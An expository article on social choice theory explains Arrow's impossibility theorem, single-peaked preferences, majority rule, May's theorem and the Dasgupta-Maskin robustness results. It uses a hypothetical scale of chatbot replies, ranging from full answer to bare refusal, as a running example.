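# Aggregating single-peaked preferences: when Arrow's conditions can be met and when they cannot

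## Rankings, Arrow's conditions and single-peaked preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one collective preference or decision. Its best-known result is an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose a group wants a rule that ranks three or more options, whatever the members' own rankings are. If every member ranks one option above another, the rule must also rank it higher, and the collective order of any two options may depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet these conditions are those under which one fixed member always prevails.

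Arrow requires a rule to work whatever the members' own rankings turn out to be. Many decisions concern a quantity, and some rankings of quantities would be odd. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%, whose second choice is 70% and whose third is 40%. We would expect the politician to like rates less and less as they rise above or fall below 20%. Economists call preferences with this shape single-peaked. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, there are rules that meet all of Arrow's other conditions without putting one member in charge.

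The possibility result for single-peaked preferences came slightly before Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in a 1948 article on committees, and one of his examples was the legal school-leaving age, as Vlek notes in the lecture slides *Duncan Black* (2009). Arrow had independently worked out an equivalent result and found about a month later that Black had already published it, according to a University of Lausanne abstract of a talk by Herrade Igersheim. In the summer of 1948, a colleague at the RAND Corporation asked Arrow how countries could have preferences as individual players do, and his attempt at an answer became the impossibility theorem. It appeared in the 1950 article, in the 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and in its now standard form in the book's second edition in 1963. Black and Arrow disputed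 priority bitterly, and Igersheim (2025) describes in *Duncan Black and group decision-making* how long Black waited for recognition.

### The reply scale and the basic terms

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The question has an obvious innocent use and a less innocent one, and the chatbot could send any of five replies:

1. a full answer
2. an answer with warnings
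3. a partial answer
4. an explained refusal
5. a bare refusal

The five replies are numbered from most helpful to most cautious, and several raters each rank all five. This scale is an illustration and is not based on a survey. Whether actual raters see such replies as points on a single line is an empirical question.

A *ranking*, or ordering, is a comparison of all the options that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the individual prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. For example, a rater might rank five replies 2-1-3-4-5, from best to worst. A ranking may contain ties unless it is *strict*. Three options have 13 possible rankings, six of which are strict.

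A ranking doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one reply to another. A rater who finds reply 3 slightly worse than reply 2 and a rater who finds it outrageous may submit the same ranking. Arrow left strength out on purpose because he thought there was no meaningful way to weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's.

A *profile* consists of one ranking from each individual, for example 1-2-3-4-5 from the first, 3-2-4-1-5 from the second and 5-4-3-2-1 from the third. The *domain* is the set of rankings individuals are allowed to have, and a profile is *admissible* if every ranking in it comes from the domain.

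A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns every admissible profile into one collective ranking. "Adopt the first rater's ranking" is an example. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) defines a *social choice function* as a rule that turns every admissible profile into one chosen option. An example is "Send the reply that the most raters put first, and in a tie the more cautious one", which selects one reply but doesn't rank the other four. Arrow's theorem, in its standard form, concerns social welfare functions.

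### Conditions on a rule

Five conditions matter for what follows.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If every individual strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y. | All raters prefer 2 to 5, so 2 must stand above 5. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y. | A rater who moves reply 5 from third place to last, and changes nothing else, cannot alter the collective order of 1 and 2. |
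| Non-dictatorship | There is no individual whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference in every admissible profile. | "Adopt the first rater's ranking" fails. |
| Anonymity | The rule treats all individuals alike: if they swap rankings among themselves, the result stays the same. | One vote per rater passes; three votes for the first rater fail. |
| Neutrality | The rule treats all options alike. | "The more cautious of two replies goes on top unless two thirds of the raters prefer the other" fails. |

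A social welfare function that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA is called *Arrovian*. Arrow's theorem does not assume anonymity or neutrality. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, present anonymity as a stronger version of non-dictatorship that one can ask for once non-dictatorship is known to be attainable.

IIA is the least obvious of the five conditions, and the familiar Borda count violates it. The Borda count gives an option one point for every other option it beats in an individual's ranking and adds up the points. Suppose five raters rank only replies 1, 2 and 3. Three of them hold 1-2-3 and two hold 2-3-1. Reply 1 gets six points and reply 2 gets seven, so reply 2 comes first. If the two raters in the minority change to 2-1-3, reply 1 rises to eight points and reply 2 stays at seven. The collective order of 1 and 2 flips because two raters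 moved reply 3, even though every rater still ranks 1 against 2 as before.

Whether this is a defect is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports the political scientist Gerry Mackie's objection that "irrelevant" is a misleading word. In the 2000 American presidential election, IIA would make the collective order of Gore and Bush independent of what voters thought of Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean defends the condition, arguing that voting methods without it invite manipulation. In the Borda example, for instance, a supporter of reply 2 can help it by ranking its closest rival last. Mackie is right that preferences about a third option can be informative, but counting them also lets raters use them strategically.

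Neutrality is a much stronger condition than it looks. It requires that if individuals divide over z and w exactly as they divide over x and y, an Arrovian rule must rank the two pairs in the same way. The encyclopedia gives the example of two transfers of money. In one, a rich Peter gives to a poor Paul; in the other, a poor Peter gives to a rich Paul. Each man prefers to have more for himself, so the pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, and neutrality requires the same verdict on both transfers. IIA does not require this. A rule can satisfy IIA and still require more support to rank a full answer above a bare refusal than to rank reply 2 above reply 3, provided the requirement for each pair stays fixed.

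### A Condorcet cycle and Arrow's theorem

Majority rule is the obvious way to rank options collectively. It puts x above y if more individuals prefer x to y than y to x. It satisfies weak Pareto, IIA, anonymity and neutrality, but its output may not be a ranking. The following example uses three raters and three of the five replies.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 (full answer) | 3 (partial answer) | 5 (bare refusal) |
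| Rater B | 3 (partial answer) | 5 (bare refusal) | 1 (full answer) |
| Rater C | 5 (bare refusal) | 1 (full answer) | 3 (partial answer) |

Raters A and C prefer reply 1 to reply 3, and raters A and B prefer 3 to 5. Transitivity would then put 1 above 5, but B and C prefer 5 to 1. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Every reply loses to some other reply, so there is no best one. If the raters vote on two replies first and then compare the winner with the third, the order of the votes determines which reply wins. Reply 5 wins if the first vote is between 1 and 3, reply 1 wins if it is between 3 and 5, and reply 3 wins if it is between 1 and 5.

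Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the article of 1950, told the same story about a community that must choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. He thought that recent votes in Congress on federal aid to schools showed the phenomenon "in a pure form". His question was whether some cleverer method would escape the trouble. The answer, in its modern statement:

> Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of individuals, at least two, and the domain contains every ranking of the options. Then no social welfare function satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship.

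Equivalently, every Arrovian social welfare function on the full domain has a dictator. The proof shows that a group's power over one pair of options extends to all other pairs. Majority rule is not a counterexample because it can produce cycles, and a social welfare function must by definition produce a ranking. With only two options, majority rule would be a counterexample, since two options cannot form a cycle. Le Breton and Weymark add that the theorem also holds if individuals may have only strict rankings. They also note that Arrow's 1951 statement contained a minor error, which Julian Blau found in 1957; the version above is from 1963.

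### Single-peaked rankings

An *axis* is a left-to-right order of the options, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the reply scale. A ranking is *single-peaked* on the axis if one option, the peak, ranks strictly above all the others and, of any two options on the same side of the peak, the nearer one ranks strictly above the further one.

If a rater's peak is reply 2, the rater must rank reply 3 above reply 4 and reply 4 above reply 5. Reply 1 lies on the other side of the peak, so the rater can place it anywhere below reply 2, and both 2-1-3-4-5 and 2-3-4-5-1 are single-peaked. The condition uses only the order of the replies, not measured distances between them. The ranking 2-4-3-1-5 is not single-peaked because it places reply 4 above reply 3, which lies between reply 4 and the peak.

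Single-peakedness can also be defined for strict rankings without mentioning a peak. A strict ranking is single-peaked on an axis if and only if, among any three options, the one between the other two on the axis is never ranked last of the three. The proof that the two definitions are equivalent takes only a few lines. Elkind and colleagues point out that Black's definition was close to the one with a peak and Arrow's was close to the one with triples.

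Suppose first that a strict ranking is single-peaked, and let b lie between a and c on the axis, with a on the left. If b is the peak, it ranks above both a and c. If the peak is to the left of b, then b lies between the peak and c, so b ranks above c. Likewise, if the peak is to the right of b, then b ranks above a. So b is never ranked last of the three.

Now suppose that a strict ranking is not single-peaked. Then there are two options x and y on the same side of the favourite option p, with x nearer to p but y ranked above x. Since p is also ranked above x, x comes last of the three. But x lies between p and y on the axis, so the ranking fails the test.

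Elkind and colleagues also prove that it is enough to check each set of three neighbouring options. For the reply scale, this means checking three triples (1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 3-4-5) instead of all ten. The rankings must be strict, because the test can fail when options are tied. A rater who puts replies 2 and 3 in joint first place, followed by 1, 4 and 5, never ranks the middle option of a triple last, but has two favourites and so no single peak.

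With three options the effect is easy to see in full. Replies 1, 3 and 5 allow six strict rankings:

| Single-peaked | Not single-peaked |
|---|---|
| 1-3-5 | 1-5-3 |
| 3-1-5 | 5-1-3 |
| 3-5-1 | |
| 5-3-1 | |

The two excluded rankings belong to people who would take either extreme over the compromise. Rater C in the cycle above has one of them. Three raters with strict rankings can form only one other cycle over these replies, with the rankings 1-5-3, 5-3-1 and 3-1-5, and it includes the other excluded ranking, 1-5-3. Three raters with strict single-peaked rankings therefore cannot form a cycle. Black's more general result is that majority rule gives a transitive ranking for any odd number of single-peaked individuals.

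For m options on a fixed axis, 2ᵐ⁻¹ of the m! strict rankings are single-peaked. We can count them by building a ranking from the bottom up. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, because a single-peaked ranking never puts an option below two others that lie on either side of it. For the same reason, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what remains. There are two possibilities at each step until one option is left, which makes m − 1 free choices.

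| Options | All strict rankings | Single-peaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

Of the 16 single-peaked rankings on the reply scale, one has its peak at reply 1, four at reply 2, six at reply 3, four at reply 4 and one at reply 5. People do not draw their rankings at random, so the shares in the last column do not estimate how often people have single-peaked preferences. Two raters can have single-peaked preferences on the same axis and still disagree about every pair, because both 1-2-3-4-5 and its reverse are among the 16.

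The raters do need to share an axis. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, warns that finding an option in each triple that nobody puts last does not guarantee one. Suppose the chatbot could also send a clarifying question. One rater ranks the options, from best to worst, as question, full answer, partial answer, bare refusal. Another ranks them as question, bare refusal, partial answer, full answer. With only two raters, every triple has an option that neither puts last, but no axis fits both rankings. The partial answer has to lie between the full answer and the refusal, since each of those is one rater's last choice of the three. If the question goes on the full answer's side of the partial answer, then the partial answer lies between the question and the refusal, and the second rater ranks it below both. If the question goes on the refusal's side, the partial answer lies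 between the question and the full answer, and the first rater ranks it below both.

### What changes when the domain shrinks

Arrow required a rule to handle every profile because he imagined a group choosing its rule before anyone knew what its members wanted. He accepted that this requirement should be relaxed when something about their preferences is known in advance. For example, if people dividing a pie are known to care only about their own slice, the rule need not handle a preference for a smaller one. Arrow had already remarked in the 1950 article that majority rule would be unsatisfactory unless one could exclude the "trouble-breeding" patterns of preference by assumption. In recent work on rankings from several criteria, *Beyond Arrow* (2026) likewise rejects the assumption that every profile can occur in benchmarking and turns to restricted domains, including single-peaked ones.

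Weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship are standards for how a rule should behave, and giving one up means accepting worse behaviour. Restricting the domain keeps these standards but adds an assumption about people's preferences, which may be false. Giving up IIA allows the use of the Borda count on any profile, but with reversals like the one between replies 1 and 2. Relaxing the transitivity of the collective ranking, so that only strict preference has to be transitive, gains little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this makes available all have a group of oligarchs, who prevail when they agree and can each veto a strict collective preference that goes against their own.

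Restricting the domain can make weak Pareto and IIA easier to satisfy but non-dictatorship harder. A rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA on a large domain satisfies them on any part of it, since there are fewer profiles on which it could fail. The same rule may become dictatorial on the smaller domain, because showing that someone is not a dictator requires an admissible profile in which that person loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee that decides by majority. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. He is always on the winning side and therefore counts as a dictator, though he is the least influential member. This happens because the restriction ties his ranking to another member's. If each member may hold any single-peaked ranking regardless of the others' rankings, each loses to the other two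 in some profile.

Restricting the domain avoids Arrow's impossibility only if it removes enough of the profiles that proofs of the theorem rely on. Le Breton and Weymark surveyed the restrictions that economists find natural, such as selfish preferences over private goods, and found that some version of the impossibility typically survives. Their exception is single-peaked preferences on a one-dimensional set of options. Even then, majority rule is guaranteed to produce a transitive ranking only when every rater's ranking fits the axis. If one rater ranks the options 5-1-3, the majority ranking may still be transitive, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

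## Majority rule on single-peaked rankings

Black showed that majority rule gives a transitive ranking for any odd number of individuals with single-peaked rankings. The proof is short and uses only the fact that nobody with a strict single-peaked ranking puts the middle of three options last.

### Why the majority ranking is transitive

Let a, b and c be three options, ordered from left to right on the axis. A single-peaked ranking never puts b last. A rater who prefers a to b must therefore rank them a-b-c, and so also prefers a to c. Likewise, a rater who prefers a to c must also prefer b to c. The raters who prefer a to b are therefore a subset of those who prefer a to c, who are in turn a subset of those who prefer b to c.

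| Ranking | Prefers a to b | Prefers a to c | Prefers b to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | yes | yes | yes |
| b-a-c | no | yes | yes |
| b-c-a | no | no | yes |
| c-b-a | no | no | no |

With an odd number of strict rankings, no vote can tie, so each group is either a majority or a minority. If the smallest group, those who prefer a to b, is a majority, then so are the other two, and the collective ranking is a-b-c. If only the two larger groups are majorities, the ranking is b-a-c. If only the largest is, it is b-c-a, and if none is, it is c-b-a. A cycle would need a majority for a over b without one for a over c, or a majority for a over c without one for b over c, and neither is possible because the groups are nested.

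Transitivity is a condition on three options at a time, so a majority relation that is transitive on every triple is transitive over all the options. The four possible majority rankings of a triple are the same four that the raters may hold. Majority rule therefore never puts the middle option of a triple last, and its ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. Elkind and colleagues give a direct proof of this, which they credit to the economist Hervé Moulin. An odd number of panels, each with an odd number of single-peaked raters, could therefore take majority votes separately and then combine the panels' rankings by majority rule without producing a cycle.

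### The median peak comes first

An odd number n of raters can be lined up by their favourites, from left to right along the axis, with raters who share a favourite in any order. The median rater is then at position (n + 1)/2, with equally many raters on either side. By the *median voter theorem*, this rater's favourite beats every other option by a majority, so majority rule ranks it first.

To see why, call that favourite m and compare it with any option x to its left. The median rater prefers m to x, and so does everyone further right in the line. Each of them has a favourite that is either m or an option to the right of m, and in the second case they prefer m to x because m lies between x and their favourite. With the median rater, they number at least (n + 1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers the options to the right of m.

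Suppose five raters have the favourites 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 on the reply scale. Majority rule ranks reply 2 first, even though more raters put reply 1 first. Reply 2 would still win if the rater whose favourite is 5 moved to 3 or 4. The numbers only record an order, so their average, 2.6, isn't meaningful.

Majority rule ranks the median rater's favourite first, but it may order the other replies differently from the median rater. With three raters, for example, A might rank the first four replies 1-2-3-4, B 2-3-4-1 and C 3-2-1-4. All three rankings are single-peaked, and B is the median rater.

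| Pair | A prefers | B prefers | C prefers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The majority ranking is 2-3-1-4, which none of the three raters holds. It begins with B's favourite, but B put reply 1 last. Elkind and colleagues, who give the same example in letters, explain the result by applying the median voter theorem repeatedly. Reply 2 wins first. With it removed, the favourites are 1 for A and 3 for both B and C, so the median is 3. With 3 also removed, only 1 and 4 remain. A and C prefer 1, while B prefers 4 and is now at the right-hand end of the line. Because different raters can hold the median position at different stages, the majority ranking need not match any rater's own.

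A poll of favourites is therefore enough to find the winner but not the ranking. If B's ranking were 2-1-3-4 instead, all three favourites would stay the same, but the majority ranking would be 2-1-3-4.

### Even numbers of raters

If one rater ranks the replies 1-2-3 and a second ranks them 2-3-1, majority rule ties reply 1 with both reply 2 and reply 3. Since 3 is then as good as 1, and 1 is as good as 2, transitivity requires 3 to be at least as good as 2. But both raters put 2 above 3, so majority rule does too, and its output is not a ranking.

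The same failure occurs in any group that divides equally between these two rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, use the same two rankings, each held by half of a large population. They call the failure a "knife-edge phenomenon" because it needs an exact split. That description fits an electorate better than a small panel. If every rater were equally likely to prefer either of two replies, independently of the others, an exact split would occur about 2.5% of the time with 1,000 raters, 8% with 100 and 25% with ten.

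Majority rule can still produce ties with an odd number of raters if one of them has no preference. If a third rater is indifferent among all three replies, both ties remain. That rater's ranking isn't single-peaked, because it has three favourites.

Strict majorities remain transitive for an even number of single-peaked raters. Any two strict majorities share a member. Suppose b lies between a and c on the line, and majorities preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. Someone would then belong to both the majority for c over a and the majority for a over b. That person would rank b last, which a single-peaked ranking does not allow. So there is always at least one unbeaten option. When an even number of raters are lined up by their favourites, the unbeaten options are the favourites of the two middle raters and everything in between. If six raters have the favourites 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, then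 replies 2, 3 and 4 are all unbeaten, although reply 3 is nobody's favourite.

Gibbard showed that requiring only strict preference to be transitive leads to oligarchs with vetoes on the full domain. But on single-peaked rankings, this weaker requirement makes majority rule acceptable for every number of raters, and nobody has a veto when there are four or more.

If the whole collective ranking must be transitive, however, no other rule can do what majority rule fails to do here:

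> Suppose there are at least three options and an even number of individuals, and each individual may hold any strict single-peaked ranking. Then no social welfare function satisfies weak Pareto, IIA, anonymity and neutrality.

The proof first shows that a rule with these properties must declare a tie whenever raters split evenly over a pair. Suppose instead that the rule puts x above y when half the raters prefer x and half prefer y. If the two halves exchange rankings, x is still above y by anonymity. But the raters now divide over y and x exactly as they previously divided over x and y, so neutrality requires y to be above x, which is a contradiction. The proof sketch of May's theorem in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) includes the same step.

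Suppose half the raters rank the replies 1-2-3 and half rank them 2-3-1. The rule must declare 1 tied with both 2 and 3, so by transitivity 2 and 3 are also tied. But every rater prefers 2 to 3, so this tie violates weak Pareto. If there are more than three replies, the argument still holds with the others placed at the bottom of both rankings in the order 4-5.

Giving up any one of the conditions, or transitivity, is enough to escape:

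| Condition given up | A rule that keeps the others | Result for 1-2-3 and 2-3-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Majority rule | 2 above 3, with 1 tied with both |
| Neutrality | Majority rule, with ties going to the more cautious reply | 2-3-1 |
| Anonymity | Majority rule, with the first rater breaking ties | 1-2-3 |
| IIA | Borda count | 2-1-3 |
| Weak Pareto | Declare all replies tied, whatever the rankings | All three tied |

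Some of these escapes have worse drawbacks than others. A rule that declares everything tied is useless, and with only two raters, the one who breaks ties is a dictator. Breaking ties towards caution does little harm, because it affects only pairs on which the raters split evenly. It is equivalent to adding an imaginary rater who always prefers the more cautious reply, which makes the number of raters odd again. A later section shows how far this method extends.

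### May's theorem on a line

The even-number problem also helps to single out majority rule from other rules. The mathematician Kenneth May had already shown in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and *positive responsiveness*. Positive responsiveness means that if x wins or ties, and then some raters move towards x while nobody moves away, x wins outright.

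The argument for May's theorem is as follows. An even split must give a tie, as shown above. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but y wins or ties anyway. If just enough raters switch from x to y to give y the support that x had before, then y wins outright by positive responsiveness. But x now has the support that y had before, so by anonymity and neutrality x must win or tie, which contradicts y winning outright.

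Without positive responsiveness, other rules also qualify, such as one that declares a tie unless at least two thirds of the individuals agree. Duggan (2017), in *May's theorem in one dimension*, shows that single-peakedness makes the condition unnecessary. In his simplest version, which applies to strict single-peaked rankings, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and transitivity when the number of individuals is odd, and no rule satisfies all four when it is even. Neutrality in its standard form already includes IIA, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, so IIA does not need to be listed separately.

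A profile with three different replies shows why no other rule qualifies. Suppose some rule with these properties ranks x at least as high as y when only m of the n raters prefer x, where m is less than half of n. By anonymity and neutrality, the same then holds for any m raters and any pair. Let m raters hold 1-2-3, let another m hold 2-3-1, and let the remaining n − 2m hold 2-1-3.

- Exactly m raters prefer 1 to 2, so the rule ranks 1 at least as high as 2.
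- Exactly m raters prefer 3 to 1, so the rule ranks 3 at least as high as 1.
- By transitivity, the rule ranks 3 at least as high as 2.

But every rater prefers 2 to 3, so the rule violates weak Pareto. A minority can therefore never force even a tie, so only majority rule remains. When m is half of n, no raters are left to hold the ranking 2-1-3, and the profile is the same one that caused the problem for an even number of raters.

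The two-thirds rule fails on this profile even when the number of raters is odd. With five raters and m = 2, the raters split two to three between replies 1 and 2, and likewise between replies 3 and 1. Neither side reaches two thirds, so the rule declares both pairs tied, yet all five raters put 2 above 3. On a single axis, then, exactly one Arrovian rule is neutral and anonymous for an odd-sized group. Any other Arrovian rule gives some raters more weight than others or favours some options.

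### Comparing rules across domains

Duggan's theorem assumes single-peaked rankings. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin asked whether another rule might do better when preferences follow a different pattern, and found that none does. Their 1998 paper proves this for collective rankings, using weak Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and transitivity, where transitivity may fail only at finitely many exceptional vote shares. According to an earlier draft, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin 1998), Maskin had already proved a similar result in 1995 for an odd number of voters. Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to avoid that assumption, which they later said presumably holds only half the time.

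The published version, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, is about choosing a winner instead of a ranking. The set-up and conditions are these:

- There are finitely many options, at least three, and all individual rankings are strict.
- The voters form a continuum, so that support for an option is a share of the population and not a headcount.
- Pareto, anonymity and neutrality have their usual meaning, restated for winners.
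- IIA takes the form that the mathematician John Nash gave it: if x wins from a set of options and some of the others drop out, x still wins.
- The rule is *generically decisive*. It picks a single winner unless the ratio of support between two options takes one of finitely many exceptional values. For majority rule on single-peaked rankings, the only such value is 1, an even split.

Dasgupta and Maskin say that a rule "works well" on a domain if it satisfies Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, IIA and generic decisiveness there. No rule works well on the domain of all rankings. If any rule works well on a domain, majority rule does too. And if a rule picks a different winner from majority rule on a domain where majority rule works well, at a ratio that isn't exceptional, then majority rule works well on some domain where the other rule doesn't.

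The proof that no rule succeeds where majority rule fails uses the Condorcet cycle from the previous section. Majority rule works well exactly when a domain contains no three rankings that form such a cycle. Single-peaked domains meet this condition, as do the larger domains discussed in a later section. So suppose that a rule works well on a domain that contains 1-3-5, 3-5-1 and 5-1-3. Divide the population into many equal groups, and suppose first that an option loses if only one group prefers it and all the others prefer the alternative.

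Suppose an option loses when only one group prefers it. Let one group hold 1-3-5, one hold 3-5-1 and all the rest hold 5-1-3. Reply 1 can't win, because only one group prefers it to reply 5. Reply 3 can't win, because only one group prefers it to reply 1. Reply 5 must therefore win, and by IIA it still wins when reply 1 drops out. But two groups prefer 3 to 5, so an option also loses when only two groups prefer it. If two groups hold 3-5-1 instead of one, the same reasoning shows that an option preferred by three groups loses. Repeating this step shows that an option loses even when all groups but one prefer it. This contradicts the starting assumption, under which such an option wins because only one group prefers its opponent. If we instead assume that an option preferred by only one group wins, the same steps also lead to a contradiction.

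Even when rankings are single-peaked, the winner under the Borda count or plurality rule, which chooses the option with the most first places, can change when a losing option drops out. In the Borda example of the previous section, three raters held 1-2-3 and two held 2-3-1, and reply 2 won. If reply 3 drops out, reply 1 wins by three to two. For plurality rule, suppose 40% of the population holds 1-2-3, 30% holds 2-3-1 and 30% holds 3-2-1. Reply 1 wins with 40% of the first places, but if reply 2 drops out, reply 3 wins with 60%. Majority rule chooses reply 2 in this population, and would still choose it if either of the other replies dropped out.

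The 2008 theorem compares the domains on which rules work, not how often people's rankings fall into them. It also leaves open whether other rules work well on a particular domain. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, address this by adding *strategy-proofness*, which requires that no coalition can misreport its rankings and get a winner that all its members prefer. If a rule satisfies this condition and the other five on a domain, that rule is majority rule.

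Majority rule is strategy-proof. If reply 2 wins, a majority prefers it to reply 3. Members of a coalition that wants reply 3 instead already rank it above reply 2, so lying cannot give it more votes against reply 2. A rule that lets reply 3 win when 60% prefer reply 2 can be manipulated. By neutrality and anonymity, it must let reply 2 win when 60% prefer reply 3. A third of the people who prefer reply 3 could then pretend to prefer reply 2, which would raise reply 2's apparent support to 60% and make reply 3 win. These results assume that people who lie must still submit rankings from the domain. If they may submit any ranking, there may be no majority winner, and Dasgupta and Maskin then draw a winner at random from the smallest set of options that beat all options outside it.

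The argument for majority rule depends on wanting all these conditions, and Dasgupta and Maskin list what happens when one drops any of the original five. Without Pareto, minority rule, under which the less popular of two options wins, does as well as majority rule. Without anonymity, a dictatorship satisfies the remaining conditions on every domain. Without IIA, the Borda count and plurality rule also satisfy the remaining conditions on every domain. Without decisiveness, rules that require a larger majority are as robust as majority rule.

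Neutrality may be the most reasonable condition to drop on the reply scale, since a developer may want a full answer to need more support than a refusal. Dasgupta and Maskin make a similar point about the United States Constitution, whose amendment rules deliberately favour the current text. Without neutrality, the most robust rule is unanimity with an order of precedence, provided the rule breaks ties consistently. If more cautious replies take precedence, the more cautious of two replies ranks higher unless every rater prefers the other. This rule never produces a cycle on the reply scale, but one rater in a hundred could keep a bare refusal above a full answer.

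## How a coalition's power spreads along a line

Under the unanimity rule that gives precedence to caution, one rater can stop a full answer from ranking above a bare refusal but cannot alone make it rank higher. When individuals may hold any strict ranking, no Arrovian rule gives anyone this one-way power. In that case, a coalition that can decide the ranking of one pair of options can decide the ranking of every pair, and Arrow's proof uses this to find a dictator. When rankings are single-peaked, the argument works only in some directions, but those are enough to describe every Arrovian rule.

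### The spreading step in Arrow's proof

A coalition is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x strictly above y whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers. In *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments*, Ehlers and Storcken (2002) also use a weaker notion, calling a coalition *semi-decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x at least as high as y whenever all its members prefer x and everyone else prefers y.

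Suppose a coalition S is semi-decisive for x over y, and let z be a third option. Its power can spread in two ways.

- **From x over y to x over z.** Let S rank the options x-y-z, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. Everyone prefers y to z, so weak Pareto puts y above z. S is semi-decisive for x over y, so x is at least as high as y, and by transitivity x is above z. The others could have ranked x and z in either order, so by IIA S is decisive for x over z.
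- **From x over y to z over y.** Let S rank the options z-x-y, and let everyone else put x below both y and z. Everyone prefers z to x, and x is at least as high as y, so z is above y. The others could have ranked y and z in either order, so S is decisive for z over y.

Starting from x over y, alternating the two moves leads to x over z, y over z, y over x, z over x, z over y, and back to x over y. S is therefore decisive for all six ordered pairs of x, y and z. With more than three options, two moves can replace both x and y with new options, so S is decisive for every pair.

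The rest of Arrow's proof shrinks the coalition. Weak Pareto makes everyone together decisive, so there is a smallest decisive coalition. Suppose it has two or more members. Let one member rank the options x-y-z, the other members z-x-y, and everyone outside the coalition y-z-x. The whole coalition prefers x to y, so x is above y in the social ranking. Only the other members prefer z to y. If z is at least as high as y in the social ranking, they are semi-decisive without the first member, and therefore decisive for every pair. Otherwise y is above z, so x is above z too. Only the first member prefers x to z, so that member alone is decisive for every pair. Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive, which is a contradiction. The smallest decisive coalition therefore has one member, who is a dictator.

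### Which rankings the step needs

The profile in the shrinking argument is a Condorcet cycle, so it cannot occur when all rankings are single-peaked. The spreading step runs into trouble even earlier. Each move uses one ranking for the coalition and two for everyone else:

| Power spreads from x over y to | Coalition's ranking | Others' rankings | Never last |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over z | x-y-z | y-x-z, y-z-x | y |
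| z over y | z-x-y | z-y-x, y-z-x | z |

A strict single-peaked ranking never puts the middle of three options last. All the rankings in a row are therefore single-peaked only if the option in the last column lies between the other two on the axis. For options a, b and c, from left to right, there are twelve possible moves, two from each ordered pair. Single-peakedness blocks eight of them because they need someone to hold a-c-b or c-a-b. The other four form two chains:

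- a over b → a over c → b over c
- c over b → c over a → b over a

A weaker version of the step still doesn't allow the other moves. Ehud Kalai and Eitan Muller studied in 1977 which domains allow power to spread, and Busetto and Codognato restate their conditions in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Strategy-Proof and Non-Dictatorial Social Choice Functions* (2009). If the domain contains both x-y-z and y-z-x, power for x over y spreads to x over z, and power for z over x spreads to y over x. This version needs only two rankings, but x comes last in one and z in the other, so y must again be between them on the line.

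Kalai and Muller showed that a domain admits a non-dictatorial Arrovian rule if and only if a coalition's power over some pairs can fail to spread to the rest. When people can disagree about every pair, this means that some set of ordered pairs is closed under their conditions and is neither empty nor complete. On a line, the pairs that rank the left option above the right one form such a set. Neither of the two chains leads from "left over right" to "right over left". Busetto and Codognato check the remaining conditions for strict single-peaked rankings, including the case of infinitely many options.

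### The one-directional lemma

Ehlers and Storcken replace Arrow's spreading step with the following lemma.

> Let a, b and c be options in this order from left to right, and consider an Arrovian rule on single-peaked rankings.
> (i) A coalition that is semi-decisive for a over b is decisive for a over c.
> (ii) A coalition that is semi-decisive for a over c is decisive for b over c.
> The same holds with left and right exchanged.

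To prove (i), let the coalition rank the options a-b-c, and let everyone else rank them b-a-c or b-c-a. Everyone prefers b to c, so b is above c. Since a is at least as high as b, a is above c. To prove (ii), let the coalition rank them b-a-c, and let everyone else rank them b-c-a or c-b-a. Everyone prefers b to a, and a is at least as high as c, so b is above c. The others may divide in any way over a and c in (i), and over b and c in (ii), so IIA extends each result to every profile in which the coalition's members agree on that pair. All these rankings are single-peaked, and each can be part of a single-peaked ranking of a longer list of options.

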